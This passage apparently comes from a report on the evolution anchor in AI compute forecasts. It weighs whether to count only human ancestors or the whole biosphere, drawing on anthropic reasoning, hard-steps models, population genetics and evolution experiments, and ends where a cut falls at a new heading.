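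This argument assumes that success was about equally likely at any time. If every lineage first had to spend hundreds of millions of years evolving large brains, many might have become ready to evolve human intelligence at about the same time, with ours slightly ahead. The late date would then reflect how long an attempt takes rather than how rarely attempts succeed.

### Shared ancestors

Lineages share ancestors, but the calculation so far treats them as separate runs. Humans and chimpanzees had the same ancestors until about six million years ago, or for about 99 percent of the time since the first neurons. If those ancestors had missed an early step needed for human intelligence, neither lineage would have reached it.

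The number of successful lineages doesn't show how unlikely a step in their shared ancestor was. Suppose a common ancestor has some feature that intelligence requires with probability a, and each of its N descendant lineages then succeeds with probability b. If any lineage succeeds, the ancestor must have had the feature, so the number of successes then depends only on Nb. With Nb = 1, the chance of exactly one success, given at least one, is 0.58 even if a = 1/1,000. But with that value of a, a programmer starting from before the ancestor would need to run about a thousand times as many simulations as one who started with the feature in place.

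Evidence from crows and octopuses also can't show how hard it was to evolve the ancestor they share with us. Shulman and Bostrom describe a worse case. Suppose the first nervous system to evolve takes over every niche and prevents other designs from arising, and most designs can't scale up to human-level intelligence. Then each planet counts as one attempt, however many animal lineages it has.

### Unequal attempts

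A nematode lineage is much less of an attempt at human intelligence than a primate lineage. When lineages have different chances of success, the expected computation per success is their total computation divided by the sum of those chances. Suppose 100 lineages each have a 1/100 chance of success, three million others each have a one in a billion chance, and every lineage performs as much computation as ours, L. Together they perform about three million times L per expected success. The first 100 alone perform 100 times L per expected success, because the other three million account for nearly all of the computation but only 0.3 percent of the successes.

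So a failed attempt belongs in the total only if a programmer could not have told that it was hopeless. The nematode lineage is easier to recognize as hopeless in hindsight, because its early ancestors were also ours. A programmer could abandon any lineage whose brain stays below a thousand neurons for 100 million years. This rule would remove the lineage of *C. elegans* and save most of its later computation, but not the computation up to that point. A stricter rule would save more but risk abandoning an ancestor of humans during a period when its brain hardly changed.

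N also depends on where the attempt starts. If it starts at the split with chimpanzees, the only living alternatives are chimpanzees and bonobos. Starting from the first primates gives several hundred living species, from the first mammals about 7,000, and from the first animals well over a million. A later start also raises q, because more of the evolution toward human intelligence has already happened, but the estimate must still include the computation needed to reach that starting point.

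If a programmer can save progress along the way, failures become far less expensive. Say the search has three stages, each costing one unit with a 1 in 100 chance of success. Restarting from scratch after every failure costs about a million units on average:

1/(0.01)³ + 1/(0.01)² + 1/0.01 ≈ 1,010,000

Saving each successful stage and retrying only the next one brings the total to 300. Something similar happens in nature, because a species that has evolved a useful brain can split into many species that all keep it. But a programmer has to recognise successes to save them, and it may not be obvious which of many small mammals has the promising brain.

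### Why finding ourselves here may prove little

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because observers can exist only where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with two scenarios. Human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life in "Non-hard Intelligence", but on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them in "Hard Intelligence". In both scenarios, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors.

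Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would not expect to find it on their planet, so the existence of bats is evidence that sonar is not that hard to evolve. But people would find intelligence on their planet no matter how hard it was to evolve.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. The two main approaches are the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). On SSA, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers in your reference class, which might be all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. On SIA, you should also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses with many observers.

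Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference between SSA and SIA with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. On SSA, heads and tails start out equally likely, and learning this makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 percent of people would be after tails. On SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even.

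Applied to evolution, SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings leads to the right-hand column of the table of successes, which gives no lower bound on q. SIA leads to the middle column, because the number of planets where observers see one success is proportional to the chance of exactly one success. That chance peaks at λ = 1, where the whole-biosphere tally is about right. Shulman and Bostrom reason from the date when humans evolved and reach a similar view, that SIA seems to favour planets where intelligence takes several billion years to evolve and does so fairly reliably, though not always.

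Pre-emption changes both results:

| | Lineages don't block one another | The first success blocks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | q is at most a few times 1/N, so the cost is roughly B or more | The number of successes reveals nothing about q |
| SIA | q is near 1/N, so the cost is near B | q is probably at least about 1/N, so the cost is between L and roughly B |

None of this favours the lineage-only tally in particular. At best, pre-emption makes it possible again.

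Even if the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely as Non-hard Intelligence, someone using SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong empirical conclusion with hardly any appeal to evidence may seem objectionable. They add that if advanced civilisations run large numbers of simulated people, SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, because a few civilisations could then produce most of the observers.

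Brewer and colleagues also recommend conditioning both on your existence, with all your memories, and on your having been "selected" from the observers there are. This keeps the sampling step of SSA without favouring universes that have more observers. They conclude that the early appearance of life on Earth does not rule out life being very rare.

A related dispute concerns the origin of life. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) sets out the standard argument, from the physicist Brandon Carter, that observing life on Earth is no evidence about how easily life starts, because we were certain to observe it either way. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) defends the view of a critic, Whitmire, who thinks one should use the probability, before life arose, that it would arise. By that reasoning, our existence is evidence that life starts easily. If the same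 holds for intelligence, the middle column is right even for people who reject SIA.

### Hard steps

Carter also argued from timing that intelligence is rare. He saw no reason why the typical time to evolve observers should be close to the Sun's lifetime, since biology and stellar physics have little to do with each other. If the typical time were much shorter, humans should have appeared early, whereas if it were much longer, only a few lucky planets would produce observers, and they would tend to do so late. Humans appeared fairly late, so he concluded that observers typically take much longer to evolve than the time a planet has available.

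He explained the delay with hard steps, which are necessary developments expected to take longer than the time available. The chance of completing n such steps in time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ, so doubling the time roughly doubles the chance of completing one step and quadruples the chance of completing two.

The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails. In one successful run, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks took much less time than the others, but the three hard ones took similar times, although the hardest is a hundred times harder than the easiest of the three. In successful runs, the time left after the last lock also tends to be about as long as a hard lock took.

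This lets us put an upper limit on the number of steps without knowing how hard they were. If Earth has used about 4.5 of its 5.6 billion habitable years, the share of successful planets that finish this early is (4.5/5.6)ⁿ, where n is the number of steps. The share is close to the 21 percent Hanson calculated for seven steps, and about 1 percent for twenty. Shulman estimates that there were 0 to 7 steps, with probably no more than one since the first primates.

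### Erdil's correction

Ege Erdil raised the problem of luck for the evolution anchor in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. He reasoned that if evolution runs on many planets and succeeds on few, the estimate should be divided by the probability that this much computation is enough. This is the c/q rule with planets as the attempts. Selection effects make that probability very hard to bound, so he worried that the estimate might be worthless.

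A commenter replied that running N separate searches and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search N times as long. Erdil then estimated how large the correction might be using Hanson's model of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand rapidly and visibly change the space they occupy. From the model's typical distance between such civilisations, he inferred that about one planet in 10²⁰ produces one within ten billion years. With n hard steps, the chance grows as tⁿ, so raising it from 10⁻²⁰ to roughly even odds takes a run 10^(20/n) times as long. That is 100 times as long for ten steps, 10¹⁰ times for two, and 10²⁰ times for one.

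Ahuja and Schmidt summarise this as a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP to as much as 10⁴⁷. Their plausible range for Hanson's model is 3 to 12 hard steps, and three steps would imply slightly more than six orders. They posted their report as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked, and they stress that these numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model. That model implicitly uses SSA, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, so an advocate of SIA need not accept the correction.

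The figure of one in 10²⁰ also covers the path from a lifeless planet, including the origin of life and of complex cells. The evolution anchor starts with the first neurons, so only luck after that point should affect it. If the 10⁻²⁰ came from ten equally hard steps, each would have a chance of very roughly 1 in 100. If only one of those steps came after the first neurons, it would multiply the anchor's expected compute by about 100.

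Another suggestion in the discussion of Erdil's post was to widen the range around the estimate instead of raising it, since evolution might have been unlucky as well as lucky. But the two possibilities are not symmetrical, because bad luck can only have delayed humans by as long as Earth has been habitable, while there is no limit to how unlikely our success might have been.

Erdil also says that no correction is necessary if everything that matters for general intelligence developed while apes were becoming humans, because luck in earlier steps would then be irrelevant to AI. He infers that this transition was not a hard step, since it took a few million years and hard steps should take hundreds of millions each. Ahuja and Schmidt put the period at the last ten million years and the most recent hard step at around 300 million years ago.

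That inference depends on when we start measuring. Carter proposed "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as a hard step, and Mills and colleagues found that every list of candidate steps they surveyed included the origin of humans. The step was too quick to be hard if we measure from the first apes, but if we measure from the first animals, it took roughly 600 million years, which is about as long as a hard step should take. Measuring from the first animals also means that every animal lineage since then was a chance for the breakthrough to happen, as the argument from failed attempts requires.

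### Were there any hard steps?

Mills and colleagues challenge the reasons for believing in hard steps at all. Proponents usually pick developments that happened only once, on the assumption that anything likely would have happened repeatedly. But a development could also have happened only once because of priority effects, or because it destroyed the conditions it needed to happen again, as life may have done by adding oxygen to the air.

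Other instances may also have left no trace. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancient cell absorbed a bacterium. Biologists long treated this event as unique, until they learned that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had absorbed a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If they had died out a billion years ago, nobody would have recognised them as a second case.

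Mills and colleagues attribute the late appearance of humans to the environment. People can live permanently only with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's atmospheric oxygen, and Earth did not reliably reach that level until 420 to 400 million years ago. Animals had existed for perhaps 200 million years by then. Their failure to produce anything like a human in that time is weak evidence about q, because no lineage could have succeeded without enough oxygen, which a programmer could supply from the start.

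Mills and colleagues claim to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it, and researchers still treat the question as open. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) presents both the hard steps proposed by Carter and Hanson and the alternative that there were none. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) defends its very simple model of spreading civilisations partly by arguing that a more elaborate 2021 model depends on an assumption about evolution that Mills and colleagues criticised.

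Most of the dispute concerns periods before brains existed. Of the five most popular candidates for hard steps, the origins of life, photosynthesis and complex cells came long before neurons, and animal multicellularity arose before them or around the same time. Only the origin of humans clearly falls within the period the anchor covers. Mills and colleagues doubt that this step was hard, because other animals have most of the components of human intelligence, such as tool use, problem-solving and communication, to some degree. But a lineage that has these components is not necessarily likely to develop them further. Octopuses and crows may have been clever for tens of millions of years without approaching human abilities.

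Shulman lists three ways to interpret these animals, and each gives a different total. The first is that human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a brain like a crow's, in which case q is high and most other lineages are unfinished or were pre-empted. The second is that a hard step may separate such animals from humans, in which case the clever lineages, at least, are failed attempts and belong in the count. The third is that the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system by luck, in which case even the whole biosphere is too small a sample.

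Evidence from other planets could help answer this question. If Mills and colleagues are right that there are no hard steps, signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. A large enough survey would show how often a biosphere produces a technological species, and so whether one biosphere's worth of computation is usually enough to produce one.

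## How much does a wide search add to a long one?

A tally in FLOP counts a thousand animals that live for one year the same as a line of single animals that lasts a thousand years. The two are equally useful if success depends on one lucky event, because simultaneous tries are then as good as successive ones. But if each improvement has to build on the one before, adding animals to a generation soon stops helping, while adding generations still helps. This matters most for the whole-biosphere tally B, since most of its computation happened in parallel, in enormous populations and millions of separate species.

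In her report, Cotra thinks natural populations were probably "far too large from a computational-efficiency standpoint", because the number of animals alive at any time depends on how many a habitat can feed, and nobody tuned it to save computation.

A lock with ten dials of ten digits each shows why. If the lock gives no sign until all ten digits are right, ten billion people with identical locks could each try a different combination and find the right one in a single round. One person working alone could need the same number of tries, which would take centuries. Now suppose each dial clicks when it is right, and only then can the next one turn. One person needs at most 100 tries. Ten people who share what they find need at most ten rounds, or 100 tries in total. A million people also need up to ten rounds, but they use up to ten million tries, nearly all of them redundant.

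### Why large populations waste mutations

Population geneticists have worked out where the redundancy starts. *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (Desai and Fisher, 2007) models a population of N individuals that reproduce asexually. Each individual has a chance U per generation of acquiring a beneficial mutation, and each such mutation raises its carrier's growth rate by s.

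If beneficial mutations are rare, each one spreads through the whole population before the next appears. NU of them arise per generation, about a fraction s escape early loss by chance (the exact fraction depends on how one models births and deaths), and each one that spreads adds s to everyone's growth rate. The speed of adaptation is therefore

v = NUs²

Doubling the population doubles the speed, so every animal contributes its full share and a FLOP tally is fair.

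This stops being true once NU approaches 1/ln(Ns). Several beneficial mutations then spread at the same time in different families, and without sex they can't end up in the same animal. At most one of those families can take over. Meanwhile, a family that already has one beneficial mutation gains a second, then a third, until a small group of animals has several more than the average. Their descendants will replace all the others, so a beneficial mutation in an average animal is eventually lost.

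A larger population consists mostly of more average animals. It helps only indirectly, because the leaders take longer to replace a larger population and can get further ahead in the meantime. Desai and Fisher's formula for this case is

v ≈ s² × [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / [ln(s/U)]²

If s = 0.01 and U = 10⁻⁵, then in a population of a million, ln(Ns) is 9.2 and ln(s/U) is 6.9. The speed of adaptation, v, is therefore 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per generation, and the fittest individuals are about three mutations ahead of the average. In a population of a trillion, which is a million times larger, v is only 3.4 times as high, at 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the fittest individuals are about seven mutations ahead.

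The next table applies their formulas to several population sizes, including a separate one for the two smallest. The last column shows the number of lives it takes to gain one improvement, which is the population multiplied by the number of generations.

| Population | Generations per improvement | Lives per improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10,000 | 10⁷ |
| 10⁴ | 1,500 | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁶ | 410 | 4 × 10⁸ |
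| 10⁹ | 190 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 10¹² | 120 | 10¹⁴ |

If every life takes the same amount of computation, the population of a trillion uses ten million times as much per improvement as the population of a thousand. But the larger population finishes sooner, which might matter to a programmer with many processors and little time. The programmer also can't shrink the population indefinitely, because chance overwhelms selection once N falls to around 1/s, or 100 individuals in this example.

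The simple model assumes that every beneficial mutation helps equally, regardless of which others are present, that no mutations are harmful, and that the environment never changes. *Asymptotic behavior of the rate of adaptation* (2007) allows for harmful mutations and proves that, if some mutations are beneficial, the speed of adaptation in very large populations grows at least almost as fast as the logarithm of the population size, N. Larger populations therefore still gain at least a little speed when some mutations are harmful.

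### How sex changes the result

Nearly all vertebrates reproduce sexually, and sex can combine two beneficial mutations from different families in one descendant, so fewer mutations are lost. *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* tested this in the bacterium *E. coli* by comparing lines that could exchange genes with lines that could not. In the lines with a high mutation rate, one mutation in the gene *spoT* gave its carriers an advantage of about 9.4 percent over the original strain but a much smaller one over bacteria living at the same time. Those bacteria had evidently acquired beneficial mutations of their own, as Desai and Fisher's model would predict.

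Sex doesn't remove the waste entirely. Genes that sit close together on a chromosome usually pass to offspring together, so a new beneficial mutation may be stuck next to an inferior version of a neighbouring gene. When a better version of the neighbour spreads, the new mutation disappears unless the chromosomes swap pieces at a point between the two genes. Mutations are most vulnerable to this loss while they are rare.

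Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, estimate how fast a sexual population can adapt before this interference becomes severe. They put the ceiling at roughly one improvement per centimorgan every 200 generations, regardless of population size or the strength of selection. A centimorgan is the distance between two points on a chromosome that an exchange separates in about 1 percent of generations. In their simulations the rate rose above this ceiling, but only very slowly.

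The human genome is roughly 3,500 centimorgans long, which sets a ceiling of about 17 improvements per generation. With the same s and U as before, and a fraction of about 2s of mutations escaping early loss, a population of a million would gain 2NUs = 0.2 improvements per generation if none interfered. That is about eighty times the rate for an asexual population of the same size, but still so far below the ceiling that interference hardly matters. The ceiling starts to matter at around 100 million individuals. Going from a million individuals to a trillion would speed up adaptation roughly ninetyfold, compared with 3.4-fold without sex and a millionfold if the rate grew in proportion to population size.

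A programmer could mix genes more thoroughly than nature does. Some genetic algorithms draw each of an offspring's genes separately from the whole population, so that no gene has fixed neighbours. Weissman and Barton find that even with this mixing, the speed of adaptation grows only with the logarithm of the supply of mutations once adaptation is fast enough to cause most of the variation in how many offspring individuals have.

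These results barely change the lineage-only tally L if our ancestors were never very numerous. The earlier estimates put ancestral primate populations between a million and 20 million, well below the point where extra animals stop helping. The high estimate of 10¹¹ fish is far above that point, since a thousandth as many, 100 million, would adapt perhaps half as fast. Fish and early land vertebrates make up about 90 percent of the high estimate of L, so cutting their numbers to 100 million would reduce it from 10³⁸ FLOP to about 10³⁷, even allowing for the extra time.

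The effect on B could be much larger. Shulman and Bostrom's 10¹⁹ insects, divided among about a million species, average 10¹³ per species. If 100 million per species would do nearly as well, a programmer could simulate one insect in 100,000 and still run every species. Applying the same cut to the whole of B would lower it from 6 × 10⁴² FLOP to 6 × 10³⁷, only about thirty times the middle estimate for L. Most of the difference between the two tallies would then come from the large populations within species, not from the number of species.

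That figure shows how sensitive the total is, but it isn't a good estimate. Nobody knows U for the mutations that matter here. If beneficial mutations were a thousand times rarer, useful populations could be a thousand times larger. Very large populations can also do things that neither model includes, such as finding a pair of mutations that help only in combination. Weissman and Barton call their model a best case for adaptation because beneficial mutations never run out in it. If a species often has to wait for its surroundings to change before new mutations would help, extra animals add even less.

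### Running many lineages and keeping the best

Even with smaller populations, B would still contain millions of species that can't exchange genes. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the commenter who argued against Erdil that one long search beats many parallel ones was John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI (not the Shulman who wrote with Bostrom). In a comment on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he wrote that selecting one of many parallel computations only helps to "guess something that is impossible to deduce in any other way".

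He had planets in mind, with Earth selected from many, but the argument also applies to lineages on one planet. Suppose that intelligence requires thousands of small improvements, and that each lineage accumulates them at random times at the same average rate. When the average lineage has 10,000 improvements, the typical deviation from that average is its square root, or 100. The luckiest of three million lineages will be about five deviations ahead, with 10,500. An average lineage would reach the same number by running 5 percent longer. In this case, the best of three million lineages gets only slightly further than an average one, although together they perform three million times as much computation.

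Hard steps give a different answer. Running K lineages multiplies the chance of completing n of them by K, while running one lineage K times as long multiplies it by about Kⁿ, as long as the chances remain small. So K lineages are worth one lineage that runs K^(1/n) times as long. For three million lineages, and with L at 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP:

| Hard steps since the first neurons | Equivalent length of one lineage | Computation (FLOP) |
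|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million times as long | 6 × 10⁴² |
| 2 | 1,700 times | 3 × 10³⁹ |
| 3 | 140 times | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| 7 | 8 times | 2 × 10³⁷ |

The whole-biosphere tally is therefore easiest to defend if there has been exactly one hard step since the first neurons, because searching more lineages then helps as much as searching for longer. One is also a plausible number, since the origin of humans is the only popular candidate that clearly falls in that period. Schulman's objection is strongest if intelligence came from many small improvements or several hard steps, and very weak if it came from a single hard step.

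Erdil agreed with the general point but didn't think it solved his problem. In an infinite universe the number of planets has no upper limit, so even very slow growth in the value of extra planets could make the correction arbitrarily large. That reply doesn't apply to animals, because Earth has had a finite number of species, and if each extra one adds little, all of them together may add little.

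A practical objection to replacing width with length is that a lineage run 1,700 times as long would have to survive for a trillion simulated years, and most species last only a few million. The calculation also assumes that a lineage never loses a step it has completed, but in nature it can, as when cave animals lose their eyes. Having many lineages protects against both extinction and such losses.

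### The winning line in a digital experiment

In experiments with evolving computer programs, researchers can record every ancestor and so compare the winning line directly with the whole search. Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami (2003), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, used Avida, software in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. Each of their 50 populations had room for 3,600 programs and started with a program that could only copy itself. A program earned extra processor time by performing any of nine logic functions, with larger rewards for harder functions. The hardest, EQU, identifies where the binary digits of two numbers match.

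EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In the population the team studied most closely, the line of descent from the first program to the first one that could perform EQU had 111 steps. Of these, 45 were improvements, 48 made no difference and 18 made the program worse at the time. An average run tested about 12 million different genomes, so this line contained roughly one in every 100,000 genomes tested.

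The experiment has counterparts to the ancestral line, the ancestral population and the biosphere. Counting the whole successful population instead of only the line of descent multiplies the total by about 100,000. Adding the 27 populations that failed, by the rule that a success requires c/q, only doubles it again. Nearly all the failed attempts were inside the successful population, so a lineage-only tally that counts whole ancestral populations already includes them. If nature worked the same way, leaving out other lineages would be a minor error. But Avida's designers chose a target that about half of their populations could reach, and nobody knows whether half of all animal lineages could reach human-level intelligence.

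The team also ran 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None of them evolved it, even though they tested about 21 million genomes each on average, almost twice as many as the populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions. Those functions had served as stepping stones, and the extra tries could not make up for their absence. Ranking the runs by total computation would have put the 50 failures above the runs that produced 23 successes.

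These populations were tiny compared with those of most animals, and people had chosen both the target and the rewards for steps toward it, so the experiment can't show how wide a search natural selection needed. But it shows that the same amount of computation can be ample or useless, depending on whether intermediate steps are rewarded.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli* is closer to nature. In 1988 he started twelve populations from nearly identical bacteria, and every day since then the laboratory has moved a hundredth of each population to fresh growth medium. The medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, a variant that could eat it appeared in one of the twelve populations.

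In *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested whether this was a lucky event that could have happened at any time or one that needed the thousands of generations before it. They thawed bacteria that the laboratory had frozen at different points in the successful population's history and let them evolve again. New citrate-eaters appeared several times, but only among bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. The team also tested about 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor and found none.

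The successful population produces about half a billion cells a day, so it had produced some 2.4 trillion by the time it evolved the new ability. The team tested more than three times as many ancestral cells, and none evolved it. Earlier mutations had apparently made the last step possible, or at least much more likely, and a wide search from the original starting point couldn't make up for their absence.

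Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) later grew *E. coli* in conditions that made citrate far more valuable, and citrate-eaters appeared within about 100 generations. The long wait in Lenski's flasks was thus partly due to weak selection for citrate use. Most selection on animals has similarly favoured traits other than intelligence. A fitness function that selects more directly for the desired trait can reduce both how long and how wide a search needs to be.

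Bacteria reproduce without sex, so beneficial mutations interfere with one another more than in fish or apes. Eating citrate is also a single new ability, and one success in twelve populations gives only a very rough estimate of the chance that a population evolves it.

### Keeping old versions

Both experiments favour length, but a long search can run into a dead end. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows what width can add in that case. Its system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system chooses an existing agent, which reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, creating a new agent. The language model stays the same. The new agent takes a coding test and joins an archive if it still runs and can edit code.

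The archive also keeps agents that score poorly. The system favours parents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance of being chosen. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version that had no archive, in which each new agent always built on the most recent one. This version, which is about as close as a search can get to pure length, did worse. The archive let the system return to an older agent whose design turned out to be useful only much later. This took hardly any parallel computation, since the system ran only two to four rounds at a time.

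The comparison somewhat understates the value of a long search, because an agent that always builds on the latest version keeps harmful changes as well as good ones, whereas selection within an animal population removes many harmful mutations. A fairer test would compare the archive with a single population that is under selection and uses the same amount of computation.

The search was also far narrower than natural evolution. Eighty rounds produce at most 80 new agents, so even if the winning line had only five agents, they would make up about 6 percent of the total, compared with one genome in 100,000 in Avida. The main reason is probably that the changes weren't random. A language model proposed them after reading the test results, and people had chosen the tests. The system also saved computation by giving each new agent only ten tasks at first and testing only the promising ones further.

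Evolution can only continue from species that are still alive, so other species serve as backups in case a lineage dies out. If our ancestors had died out with the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, other mammals might have taken their place with little loss. If all mammals had died out, evolution could still have continued from the ancestors of crows, but these had by then been separate from ours for well over 200 million years and would have lacked whatever mammals had gained since. Our ancestors survived, so none of these backups was needed. Whether the backups belong in the total depends on how likely our ancestors were to die out. Their survival is poor evidence about that because of the observation selection effect.

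## How much does the choice change an AI forecast?

In a forecast based only on the evolution anchor, counting every animal instead of only human ancestors delays the date by about nine years if training runs keep growing fivefold a year, and by decades if growth slows. The choice changes the median date by at most five years if the anchor gets a tenth of the weight, as it did in Cotra's forecast.

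### Upper bound or best guess

Some people use the anchor as an upper bound, an amount of computation that would surely be enough. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, did this in his summaries of Cotra's work. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he calls the evolution analysis very conservative, because machine learning progresses much faster than natural selection. But he thinks it answers the objection that human brains reason in some way no current AI could match. He argues that someone who could essentially rerun the whole history of natural selection should be able to rediscover whatever is special about brains. Even this analysis gave about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100.

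In a follow-up, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky says that Cotra's method leaves out too much to identify the most likely year. He uses it instead to judge which dates would be surprising. Cotra projects that by 2100 developers could afford as many computations as all animals in history performed. This is one of Karnofsky's reasons for putting the chance of transformative AI by then at two in three.

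His argument requires counting the whole biosphere. If a programmer reran only our ancestors' evolution, a sceptic could reply that our ancestors might never have become intelligent without their predators and rivals. An upper bound should use the largest total that anyone can reasonably defend, because counting too few animals can make the bound false, while counting too many makes it less useful. That total would include insects, which Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP leaves out, and adding them at the rate used for nematodes makes it 60 times larger. In Cotra's model, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and better algorithms halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years. Developers would therefore reach the larger total seven to nine years later, assuming that their spending had stopped growing.

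In a best guess, unlike an upper bound, an overestimate is as bad as an underestimate, so other animals should count only as far as they contributed. The total is then L + d × (B − L), where L is the lineage's computation, B is the whole biosphere's, and d is the fraction of the other animals' computation that counts. If d is close to zero, the total is near the middle lineage-only estimate of 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. This is below 10³⁸ FLOP, the highest median among Cotra's other anchors, so the evolution anchor would no longer be the top of her range.

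Both uses came up in the discussion under Sempere's post. Sempere found the anchor compelling because he believed rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans. He thought this gave even sceptics a reason to take AI risk this century seriously. Kokotajlo was surprised that anyone relied on the anchor so heavily. He treated it as a loose upper bound and thought people should stop both placing a lot of probability on it and extrapolating Moore's law towards it over many decades.

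Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also gave the anchor very little weight. Kokotajlo had defended it by arguing that a simulated environment could fit within Cotra's total. Shah replied that simulations might not become more efficient as quickly as machine learning does, so the argument didn't clearly support an upper bound. Similarly, nobody has shown that a lineage-only total would be enough for training, though it may be a good guess at what training would take.

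### From orders of magnitude to years

If the largest training run grows by a constant factor each year, the time until it reaches some target is

years = log₁₀(target / largest run so far) / log₁₀(yearly growth)

As of September 2025, the largest training run with a published estimate was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to the research organisation Epoch AI. If the training compute of the largest runs grows fivefold a year from there, each further order of magnitude takes 1/log₁₀(5), or about 1.4, years.

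| Total | FLOP | Orders of magnitude away | Years from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage only, low | 3 × 10³⁴ | 7.8 | 11 |
| Lineage only, round figure | 10³⁵ | 8.3 | 12 |
| Lineage only, middle | 2 × 10³⁶ | 9.6 | 14 |
| Lineage only, high | 10³⁸ | 11.3 | 16 |
| Cotra's nematodes | 10⁴¹ | 14.3 | 20 |
| Whole biosphere, nematode rate per neuron | 6 × 10⁴² | 16.1 | 23 |
| Whole biosphere, 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron | 2 × 10⁴⁴ | 17.6 | 25 |
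| Cotra's total with Erdil's largest correction for luck | 10⁴⁷ | 20.3 | 29 |

Replacing Cotra's figure with a round lineage-only total of 10³⁵ brings the forecast date forward from about 2045 to 2037. If there has been a larger training run since Grok 4, every date would come forward by the same amount.

These dates are not forecasts, because they leave out improvements in algorithms, which let developers achieve the same result with less computation, and depend on the growth of training runs not slowing for decades. They also depend on the hypothesis itself, that a system trained with enough computation would be transformative.

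Counting the whole biosphere (6 × 10⁴² FLOP) instead of the human lineage alone (2 × 10³⁶ FLOP) raises the compute estimate by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The resulting delay in the forecast depends heavily on the growth rate, as the next table shows.

| What grows | Yearly growth | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Power of ordinary computers, around 2012 | 1.4 times | 43 |
| Training computation, slower estimate | 3.6 times | 12 |
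| Training computation, as assumed above | 5 times | 9 |
| Training computation and algorithms together | 10.7 times | 6 |

The slowest rate comes from Shulman and Bostrom, who wrote that ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. The rates of 3.6 and 10.7 are recent Epoch AI figures, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses to assess Cotra's forecast.

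### Limits on growth

Fivefold growth can't continue for long if it comes mainly from buying more chips. The hardware and software limits in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, show how much a slowdown could matter.

By default, the model assumes that a dollar's worth of chips can perform 10¹⁸ FLOP a year at the start of 2025 and can never perform more than 10²³. The ceiling is based on an estimate of how energy-efficient conventional chips could become and an electricity price of a cent per kilowatt-hour. At that ceiling, a trillion dollars' worth of chips would perform 10³⁵ FLOP a year. They would take one year to match the round lineage-only total, 20 years to match the middle lineage estimate, a million years to match Cotra's total and 60 million years to match the count that includes insects.

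Better algorithms would shorten these times. *GATE*'s default limit on software improvement after 2025 is ten thousandfold, although another passage in the paper gives a hundred thousandfold. At ten thousandfold, the middle lineage total takes less than a day, Cotra's total takes a century, and the insect count takes 6,000 years. With these limits and a trillion dollars of hardware, a developer could feasibly run the lineage-only computation but not the whole-biosphere one, so the choice between them would determine whether the anchor gives any date at all.

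However, the limits are very uncertain. Users of the model can set the hardware ceiling anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP a year per dollar, and the software ceiling from 50 to 10⁸. A trillion dollars' worth of chips would match even the insect count in about two days with both ceilings at their highest, but would take 40 years to match the middle lineage total with both at their lowest. Spending could also exceed a trillion dollars, particularly if AI makes the economy much larger.

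### A tenth of the weight

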